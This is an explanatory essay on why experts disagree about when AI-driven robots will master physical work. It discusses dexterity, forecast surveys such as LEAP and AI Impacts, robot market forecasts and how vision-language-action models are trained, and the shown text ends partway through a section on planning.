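# Why forecasters disagree most about AI acting in the physical world

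## Physical tasks, robots and how to read a forecast

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. For most of its history, the field used little artificial intelligence. A welding arm in a car factory, for example, repeats a movement that an engineer programmed in advance. Developers now train large neural networks, related to the ones behind chatbots, to control arms, hands and legs. Some experts expect such systems to do most manual work before long, while others expect that to take decades.

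The dates also matter outside robotics because they bear on an AI system's *physical reach*, meaning everything it can do in the material world through robots, other connected machines or people who act for it. Anyone who studies the risks of AI or plans how to oversee it has to assume something about that reach.

One explanation for the spread of dates is that physical work is harder to forecast than mental work, so experts disagree about it more. Comparing the dates is not enough to check this. Two people who each give a year for "robots" may have different abilities or events in mind, and equally wide spreads of dates can come from quite different patterns of opinion.

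### Moving about, handling objects and planning the job

A robot that clears a table after dinner needs three abilities. It needs navigation to get to the table and back without hitting the chairs, and manipulation to pick up plates, glasses and a crumpled napkin. It also needs planning to decide what goes in the dishwasher, what goes in the fridge, and when the table counts as clear. The word "robotics" covers all three abilities, although they have advanced at very different speeds.

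Robots have progressed furthest in navigation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed robot performance on concrete tasks and found that robots were already delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting underwater structures. Most work that involves handling objects was still largely confined to the laboratory. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to navigation allowing larger errors. A robot can stray 10 cm from its path and still cross a room, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

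A drinking glass is about 7 cm wide, so a gripper that opens to 11 cm has 2 cm to spare on each side. If the gripper is off by 10 cm, its fingers either knock the glass over or close on air. Even a perfectly placed gripper has to press with the right force, since a weak grip lets the glass slip and a strong one cracks it, and a camera does not measure force. Gripping mistakes can also be irreversible. When a robot drifts on its way across a room, the software uses the next camera image to correct its course, but it cannot undo a broken glass. Skill that depends on fine control of force, touch and finger or tool position is called *dexterity*.

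Some kinds of navigation are still hard, though. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Rodney Brooks wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Brooks, a roboticist, is a well-known sceptic about humanoid robots, but he is also a founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Some kinds of handling are fairly easy. A cardboard box keeps its shape, and a warehouse owner can arrange the building around the machine. A towel is harder to handle because it has no fixed shape, so no programmer could list in advance every form it might take when a robot lifts it from a heap.

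Language models help most directly with planning. Epoch AI expects general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 to increasingly interpret requests, choose where objects belong and track progress through long jobs. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, already connects them to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Planning may therefore be close to solved while robot hands are still clumsy, and a forecaster who thinks mostly about planning will tend to give an earlier date than one who thinks mostly about dexterity.

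### The loop of sensing, deciding and moving

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or the world around it and physically affect that world. Sensors take readings, a control system uses them to select a movement, and actuators such as motors and grippers carry it out. The movement changes the scene, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats.

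The speed of a robot's loop of sensing and acting limits what it can do. Around 2010 Pieter Abbeel and his students at the University of California, Berkeley, were teaching a robot to fold towels. The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) describes an early version of the software, which built a three-dimensional map of the cloth by matching every pixel across two camera images. Each match took two to three seconds and the method needed many viewpoints, so finding one corner of the towel could take five minutes. The robot then had to repeat the whole process for the second corner. The group later replaced this software with a version that didn't need the full map. It used a model of how cloth hangs, the lowest point of the hanging cloth, and the cloth's outline when two grippers held it up to rule out possible garments and grip points until one combination remained.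 A slow loop was tolerable for this task because a towel hanging from a gripper stays where it is, whereas a robot has only a fraction of a second to respond when a glass begins to slip.

Robots differ in what controls their movements. The welding arm follows a fixed program, with no AI involved. Many surgical robots are steered remotely by a person, which is called *teleoperation*. Teleoperation is also used to collect training data. While the person steers, the robot records its sensor readings, the movements that followed and how the task turned out. The record of one task is called an *episode*, and developers of humanoid robots typically train their software on episodes.

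The middle of the loop can also be a trained model. Developers train a *robot foundation model* on broad data, then adapt it to many robot tasks. One common type, the *vision-language-action model*, turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

Knowing whether a person or software controlled the robot helps in interpreting a demonstration. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a home robot called Neo that attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. A video of Neo folding a shirt that way is good evidence that its motors and grippers can do the chore, but no evidence about whether its software can.

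*Transfer* is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Epoch AI advises against assuming it unless someone has tested for it, because most demonstrations use robots tuned to one task in one setting. In company tests, results depend heavily on the breadth of the test. Sunday, a home-robot company, reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in a range of places new to its model. Figure's robot succeeded 56% of the time on a mix of chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026).

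### Shown, reliable, deployed

A forecast also needs a clearly defined event. "Robots will be able to fold laundry by 2030" could mean that a robot does it once on camera, that a robot does it dependably at a price that competes with a person's wage, or that robots do it in most of the places where people do it now. These events can happen decades apart. Towels make a good test case because robots have a long record of attempts at folding them.

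By the spring of 2010, a Berkeley robot had folded towels of sizes, colours and materials new to it in all 50 trials, according to Ness's *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (2010). It was slow, though, taking about 20 minutes per towel, which Abbeel's work eventually cut to a minute and a half, according to Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022). The same article describes SpeedFolding, a two-armed system from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93% success rate, compared with three to six an hour for earlier systems. A robot like the one the researchers used sold for $58,000. Businesses had also tried to automate folding. The company FoldiMate showed a prototype in 2019 with an expected price of $980 and then went silent, and its only competitor filed for bankruptcy.

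In late 2026 the French startup Gobano Robotics ran a robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin gives its success rate as 99.5%, or one failure in 200 towels, and its output as 68% of a human worker's, so the robot did about 12 hours of human work. Whether that is competitive depends on the cost of the robot and its upkeep, which the reported figures don't include. Even on a generous reading, about 16 years separate "shown" from "reliable" for one simple item in one kind of building. Household robots are further behind. According to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026), a home robot that folds laundry and tidies rooms went on preorder in July 2026 for $7,999, compared with $20,000 for Neo. DeGeurin still classes such machines as products for early adopters.

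Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from trucks and containers, looks like a better example of wide deployment. By December 2026 the Stretch fleet had unloaded 50 million boxes and was handling about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The job is narrow, and Epoch AI notes that an employee has to bring the robot to the right spot before it can start.

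Brooks is one of the few forecasters who date the events separately. His 2018 list predicts that a robot able to get around almost any American home will be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. Because there has been no demonstration yet, he now thinks the last two dates may be too early. Three people who agreed with Brooks on everything would seem to disagree by up to nine years if each had a different one of these events in mind.

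In a later essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that many bad forecasts come from confusing research, publicity, deployment at scale and economic change in this way. His example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one on a freeway near Munich in 1987. A 2007 race in a mock city made the idea seem practical, he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and in August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks also notes that copying software costs almost nothing, while every additional robot needs materials, a supply chain and support staff. He picked his cases to make a point, so they are better evidence for the order of the events than for the length of the gaps between them. Still, the difference in copying costs is a reason to expect a longer wait between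 "reliable" and "deployed" for physical work than for mental work. A survey that mixes the two events could show a wider spread of forecasts for robots even if its respondents agreed about the technology.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Forecasters may give different dates even when they are predicting the same ability and the same event. This *disagreement*, the spread between different forecasters' central estimates, is distinct from *uncertainty*, the spread within one forecaster's own probabilities. Either can change without the other. *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that disagreement can in theory rise because some people revise their forecasts while everyone remains as sure as before.

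Economists who combine forecasts have a formula that contains both quantities. Let there be $n$ forecasters with equal weight, and let forecaster $i$ spread probability over the possible years with mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$ (the square of the standard deviation). Averaging their probabilities year by year gives one combined distribution, centred on the average mean $\bar{m}$. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, set out its variance, which with equal weights is

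$$v_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2$$

Total variance equals the average of the forecasters' own variances (uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (disagreement).

In an invented example, forecaster A expects robots to reach some milestone in 2032, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and forecaster B expects it in 2050, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their variances are 9 and 100, which average 54.5. Their means are each 9 years from the midpoint, 2041, so the variance of the means is 81. The total variance is 135.5, and about 60% of it comes from disagreement between the forecasters.

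If both forecasters kept their dates but had a standard deviation of 15 years, the average of their own variances would rise to 225, the disagreement would still be 81, and its share would fall to about 26%. The headline in both cases would be that experts differ by 18 years. But in the altered case both forecasters are mostly admitting that they do not know, while in the original case A and B hold firm and incompatible views, and it is worth finding out which piece of evidence they read differently.

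The total variance describes the range of opinion, not the likely error of the combined forecast. Knüppel and Krüger show that if each forecaster judges their own uncertainty correctly on average, the combined variance is too large. In their simplest case, two forecasters each observe a different part of what determines the outcome. Averaging their central estimates cancels some of the error, so disagreement makes the average more accurate than either estimate, yet the formula adds disagreement to the total variance.

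The same algebra can be used to check for overconfidence. Whatever the true year is, the forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement. For the original A and B, the average squared error must therefore be at least 81, although their own forecasts implied an average of 54.5. One such case could be bad luck, but if a group's disagreement regularly exceeds the average variance of its members' own forecasts, some of its members are overconfident.

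Applying this to robots raises two practical problems. The first is that spreads in years tend to grow with distance. Forecasters who expect waits of 5 and 10 years differ by 5 years, while forecasters who expect 20 and 40 differ by 20, though the ratio is the same. If people place physical milestones later than mental ones, some extra spread in years is to be expected for this reason alone. The second is that if a forecaster gives even a small probability to "never", the forecast has no finite mean, so analysts have to use medians and quartiles, for which the simple sum does not hold.

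The formula also requires the spread of each person's own forecast, which few surveys collect. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, lists three of the best-known surveys that do, run by or for the central banks of the United States, the euro area and Britain. Respondents divide their probability among ranges of possible economic outcomes. If a survey collects only one date per person, analysts can calculate how much people disagree but not how uncertain each person is.

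## What the surveys and markets show

The simplest way to check whether experts disagree more about AI's physical abilities than its mental ones is to ask the same people about both. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, could be used for this. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters, people who predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

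*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The two components were roughly equal across all questions. If experts disagree most about physical abilities, robot questions should produce more disagreement than the others, but an average over all questions cannot show whether they do.

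LEAP devoted a wave to robotics before Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. Comparing the answers from the robotics wave with the panel's answers on mathematics or coding would directly test whether forecasters disagree more about AI acting in the physical world. All other evidence is weaker because it comes from different groups of people who answered differently worded questions.

### How far apart the answers are

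LEAP's experts already disagree widely on some questions about purely mental tasks. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. A tenth said 10% or less, and a tenth said 95% or more.

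The experts' answers to this question were as scattered as random picks between 0 and 100, which would have put the quartiles at about 25% and 75% and the 10th and 90th percentiles at about 10% and 90%. Answers to a question about robots could not be much more scattered than that. The experts also split widely on the share of drug sales in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, with LEAP's quartiles at 10% and 50% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

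The best-known survey that includes physical work is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The middle half of their answers on the chance of full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. That range is 59 percentage points, compared with 51 for the Millennium question, so the two questions look about equally contentious.

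The two gaps look very different in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are about 4.3 at 81% and 0.43 at 30%, a tenfold difference. Between 1% and 60% the difference is about 150-fold. Neither scale is the correct one. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 5% has barely changed their answer in percentage points but has raised the odds about fivefold. Odds are also sensitive to small changes at the low end, where people tend to round. If the lower quartile had been 3% instead of 1%, the 150-fold difference would have been about 50-fold.

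Forecasts that come as dates need another scale, and the ratio of the waiting times is a reasonable choice, since spreads in years grow with distance. Three more sets of forecasts can then join the comparison:

- In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave the chance that progress in the next few years would squeeze six years of AI advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.
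- In Wave 8, LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.
- Experts in Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market* (2026) put humanoid robots between two and ten years away from market scale.

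| Question | Kind of work | Whose answers differ | Range | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress triples in speed | Mental | Medians of two groups of forecasters | 8% to 20% | 3 (odds) |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Mental | Middle half of LEAP experts | 30% to 81% | 10 (odds) |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks | Mental | Medians of superforecasters, experts and the public | 2028 to 2037 | 5.5 (wait) |
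| Humanoids reach market scale | Physical | Individual experts in a news article | 2 to 10 years | 5 (wait) |
| Full automation by 2048 | All work | Middle half of AI researchers | 1% to 60% | 150 (odds) |

Ranking these rows would be a mistake. The only purely physical one is a range of opinions collected by journalists, who have reason to look for contrast. It also concerns sales, which depend on price and factories as well as skill. The group medians hide any disagreement within each group. A ratio of short waits is sensitive to rounding, so moving the superforecasters' date from 2028 to 2029 would cut the ratio from 5.5 to below 4. Full automation also covers mental work, so a researcher could answer 1% because they doubt robots will be capable enough or because they doubt AI will ever run a company.

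The table counts against a strong version of the claim. It shows that experts disagree a great deal about some questions on mental tasks, but not that they disagree more about robots. The full-automation row would fit the claim only if doubts about physical work produced the low answers.

*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each, it describes nine abilities, including language, problem solving, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. It treats both a plateau near today's level and systems that broadly surpass people as plausible by 2030.

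The gap between the stalled and accelerated scenarios for each ability is a poor measure of which ability is most uncertain. The OECD describes the levels of each ability in words, on a separate scale, so one step up in manipulation need not equal one step up in language. The scenarios also don't show how many people believe in them. During an earlier consultation that OECD (2025) summarises, one expert questioned whether robotics belonged in the discussion of how well AI performs specific tasks.

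### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median years as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is puzzling, and it seems to be about physical work.

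The forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks, which makes the wait from 2023 nearly four times as long. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task, people won't do any occupation better than machines.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to deployment, on the grounds that full automation of labour requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. The wording of the questions doesn't support this, since both included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have skimmed past the instruction, but it was the same in both versions.

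Another possibility is that only the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work. An AI researcher may picture writing, coding and analysis when reading "every task", but plumbers, nurses and roofers when reading "every occupation". If so, the gap would roughly measure how much longer researchers expect machines to take to master physical jobs, and would be good evidence that they treat physical work as a separate and much harder problem.

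There are several reasons to doubt that. People who got the occupation version, unlike those who got the task version, had first answered questions about particular jobs, including one they had picked as likely to be among the last automated. Having just estimated when that job would be automated, they were likely to give a late date for all jobs together.

The answers about particular jobs also fit poorly with the idea that physical work explains respondents' caution about occupations. In the 2016 edition of the survey, they expected machines to replace surgeons well before AI researchers. Surgery requires much more manual skill than AI research, so dexterity wasn't the only reason for their caution. They may have thought hardest about AI research because they knew it best.

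The occupation date is also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, while the task date moved 13 years. Robotics did not advance enough in that year to explain so large a shift, which probably reflects people making up answers on the spot to a question they had never considered.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. The survey asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50% and others for the chance by a given year, and the second format tends to produce later dates. The headline years also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves. Tom Adamczewski reworked those steps and released the code so that others could try alternatives, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

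A framing effect therefore explains most of the evidence, although the physical explanation could account for part of the gap. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask similar groups about "every mental task" and "every physical task", using the same format and the same preceding questions.

LEAP's Wave 8 supplies half of that comparison. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It could meet this definition without being able to handle physical objects. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050.

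The earlier survey's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 are hard to compare because the respondents, definitions and question formats all differ. At face value, researchers in 2023 expected machines that can do everything, including plumbing, three years before LEAP's experts expect machines that can do desk work. The true gap is larger, because 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the year by which an expert would see an even chance overall is roughly 2057. The gap doesn't show that physical work is easier than mental work, since the differences between the surveys can easily outweigh any effect of robots on the dates.

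The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the range of opinion on the panel.

The AGI question asks experts to predict what the panel will agree on, and the answers to an earlier LEAP question with a similar format were at first misreported. That question asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that events had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two numbers can differ widely, because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The scenarios also combined mental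 and physical abilities. Even the slowest included some disputed progress on household chores, so none fitted the views of a sceptic about home robots.

### Prices, shipments and jobs

One question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is whether a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. In October 2025 the combined forecast was 45%. By July 2026, with 112 forecasters taking part, it had risen to 74%.

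The question is largely about price, so a rise of 29 points in nine months may not reflect a big change of mind about robot ability. Forecasters there note that many robots, including humanoids, already sell for less than $20,000, and they attribute falling prices partly to Chinese mass production. Home robots such as Neo and its cheaper rival were already on sale at or below the limit. It is still unclear whether a cheap robot will be able to learn from video, and the question sets no standard for how well it must then do the task. A robot that learned to put socks in a basket, slowly and with many failures, might count. The forecast is also a single number, so it doesn't show how much the 112 people disagree.

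Investment banks forecast quantities instead. In 2025, Bank of America's analysts predicted 3 billion humanoid robots in use by 2060, and Morgan Stanley's predicted about 1 billion by 2050. The two forecasts are compatible, since a fleet growing by about 12% a year would go from 1 billion to 3 billion in that decade.

Berg Insight, a market research firm, forecasts that annual shipments of humanoid robots will reach 26 million units worldwide by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). The bank UBS estimated shipments at about 18,600 in 2025 and expected demand for 30,000 in 2026, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). If shipments met that demand, they would grow by 61% in a year. To reach Berg Insight's figure, shipments would have to grow from their 2025 level by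 about 62% a year for 15 years.

Analysts disagree even about how many humanoid robots shipped in 2025. *The Surge of Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that shipments would triple to 15,000 in 2026. That implies about 5,000 in 2025, little more than a quarter of UBS's count. Even Deloitte's forecast for 2026 is lower than the number UBS says companies had already shipped. The firms may define a humanoid differently, or Deloitte may have used older data. Either way, some of the spread in forecasts of robot numbers comes from disagreement over what to count.

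The forecasters can also gain from predicting a huge market. Banks earn fees when robot makers raise money and commissions when clients trade their shares, and market research firms sell reports to companies in the industry. Wang Xiaogang, the expert in the Caixin Global article who expects a tipping point by 2027, chairs a robotics company. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but it is a reason not to treat several large numbers as independent confirmation of one another. Shipment counts also don't show what the robots can do, because a robot shipped to a university laboratory or an entertainment company counts the same as one shipped to a factory.

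Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to predict how employment in particular jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. In their comments in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, they disagree sharply about physical work. One describes humanoids as experimental machines with high energy use, limited speed and immature dexterity. Another considers a near-term effect almost inevitable. A third focuses on production rather than ability, because to replace 7 million workers "you need a lot of robots".

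Building one humanoid robot for each of 7 million jobs would take more than 230 years at UBS's production rate for 2026. Production will grow, and simpler machines that unload trucks will take some of the work. Still, two forecasters could agree on when robots will be able to carry a sofa downstairs and differ by a decade on when movers will lose their jobs. Mental work has no close equivalent to this delay, because software is so easy to copy.

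### Abilities or effects

The widest disagreement may be about AI's economic effects rather than its abilities. Economists differ a lot in their forecasts of how AI will affect growth and employment. Most of the difference comes from what they think capable AI would do to the economy, and less comes from how capable they think AI will become. Two economists can accept the same description of future AI and still expect very different growth rates.

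Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, which collected expert views in 2014, found a similar pattern. Nearly all the experts agreed that AI and robotics would make huge advances by 2025, but they split evenly on what those advances would do to employment. "Huge advances" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept, so some of the agreement may have been superficial. But if the experts had disagreed mainly about robots, some would presumably have disputed that robotics would advance so much.

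This evidence suggests that experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its abilities, which is one reading of the claim that they disagree most about AI in the physical world. It doesn't show whether they disagree more about physical abilities than mental ones, because the economists' study compared abilities with effects, not one kind of ability with another. The economists may also disagree partly about physical work. Someone who thinks growth will stay slow until machines can build houses and care for patients has a view about robots, even if the survey records it as a view about the economy.

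### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of AI's mental abilities have underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panel member, also scored his own answers. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

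The largest miss was in research mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, some 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts now look too cautious as well. Their median estimate of the chance of such a breakthrough by 2040 was 60%, and a quarter of them put it at 30% or less.

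Forecasts of AI's effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there has been none. Their forecast that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 was slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

Forecasting platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Across 12 subject areas, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts on some highly consequential topics were systematically biased. A good average across a million questions is weak support for any one forecast about robots in 2030, especially since forecasters get quick feedback on elections and sports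 but almost none on household robots.

The record of robot forecasts is short, and it includes some dates that were too early and others that were too late. It doesn't justify moving all of today's robot dates earlier, as it would if these forecasts had also been too slow.

Forecasters have underestimated investment in humanoid robots. The annual *State of AI Report* predicted in 2024 that it would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. But it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. The forecasters now think they were right about the product but not about investment. They are waiting to see whether customers renew contracts and how often people have to help the robots. Deloitte's forecast of 15,000 shipments also looks too low compared with UBS's count, if both counted the same kind of machine.

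Some forecasts of robot skill were too early. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by the early 2020s. In late 2026, Gobano's laundry robot was still slower than a person, and it folded towels, which are easier to fold than the mix of clothes in a shop. Rodney Brooks's dates for home robots may also prove too early.

Folding laundry is only one task, and a small group of researchers answered that question in 2016. But forecasts from the same series of surveys were years too early on laundry and, it seems, decades too late on solving famous mathematical problems. AI researchers seem to have underestimated how hard simple object handling is and overestimated the difficulty of abstract reasoning, at least for the methods that came to dominate the field.

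Other robot forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. An expert panel in 2020 and 2021 estimated that machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes within ten years. That will be hard to score even in 2031, because dishwashers already do much of the washing, leaving people to load them, scrub pans and put things away. The result will depend on whether a judge counts a robot that takes an hour to empty the dishwasher.

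Forecasters can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same record. Those who expect robot software to improve the way language models did will treat the missed forecasts on mathematics and coding as a reason to predict earlier dates for robots. The record on laundry will matter more to forecasters who think dexterity is a separate problem.

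## The view that robots will follow the path of language models

Forecasters who expect robots to improve as language models did are thinking of a change in how developers trained those models. Until about ten years ago, developers usually trained a separate model for each task, such as translating or sorting complaints. They then found that a model did better if they first trained it on a large, mixed body of text and then adjusted it with a little data from the task. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks without any adjustment.

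Robot manipulation may now be reaching the same crossover, according to Epoch AI. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. This shows what the companies believe, though they could all be wrong together. Their belief depends on three premises:

1. Pretraining on broad data gives robots transfer.
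2. Transfer grows as developers add data and make the models larger.
3. The growth reaches work that customers will pay for before investors stop funding it.

Someone who accepts that pretraining helps can still expect robots to take decades if they think the gains will level off or the money will run out.

### Company leaders and their dates

In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to control a robot arm. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in the robot data. The model had learned who she was from the internet and connected that knowledge to a movement. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team,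 said this was when the team realised the approach could work.

Hausman now runs Physical Intelligence, a startup he founded with other former Google roboticists. Its backers include Jeff Bezos and OpenAI, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Since October 2026 it has offered its models to other robot developers, so it gains if those developers believe one general model can serve many machines.

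Other companies are betting on the same approach with different data. Epoch AI reports that Figure and Google DeepMind also build on models pretrained on images and text, while Generalist AI pretrains on a large dataset of real robot interactions. Skild AI uses simulations of many kinds of robot, and 1X, the maker of Neo, starts from models that generate video.

The boldest dates come from two executives whose companies sell robots or the technology behind them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Tesla's Elon Musk has predicted that its Optimus robot could become the biggest product ever made, go on sale to the public by the end of 2027, and cost as little as $20,000. Musk also said in January that only some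 Optimus robots were working in Tesla's factories, on simple tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics both reject the assumption that what worked for chatbots will work for robots.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Huang's prediction looks wrong. Nvidia's own newest robot model fails at most tasks that are new to its robot unless someone demonstrates them first.

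People in the industry who are less exposed to headlines give later dates. Several speakers at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 put the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics two to five years away, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, defined it as a robot that works out of the box, follows open-ended instructions and succeeds at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time, which means it could still fail one time in four.

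If RT-2 was the counterpart of GPT-3, the speakers' dates of 2028 to 2031 imply that robots are moving more slowly than language models did. ChatGPT came about two years after GPT-3, while these dates fall five to eight years after RT-2. Someone could object that RT-2 was too limited to count and that the real counterpart came in 2026, in which case a two-year wait would end in 2028. People therefore can't use the history of language models to predict a date for robots until they agree on how far along the path robots are.

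### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers start with a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Such a model can recognise a mug and describe where mugs belong, but it hasn't been trained to move a robot arm.

To make RT-2, Google trained its model to write robot movements as text. The company built three test kitchens, where people spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 short tasks, such as opening drawers and putting things in them. After training on recordings of these tasks, the model could take a camera image and an instruction and produce a string of numbers for the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, took another picture and sent it to the model for the next movement. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

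Learning from demonstrations works much like learning to predict the next word. Let $o_t$ be what the robot senses at time $t$ (its camera images and the positions of its joints), $\ell$ the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the next $H$ movements that the person steering it made. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to achieve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

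The model $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible series of movements, and training raises the probability of the ones the person chose. This formula doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so a model that learns only this way copies sloppy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones.

Writing out movements as text is slow, so Physical Intelligence's recent models add an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the main model's internal state and produces a batch of movements at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a main model with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million. Each batch contains 50 movements, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new batch.

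The action expert begins with random numbers and corrects them in a few steps until they form a plausible movement. This helps because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the demonstrations go round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average will drive the gripper into the cup. Starting from random numbers lets the action expert produce a path round one side.

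A long job also needs a plan. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, split the problem into two predictions by the same model:

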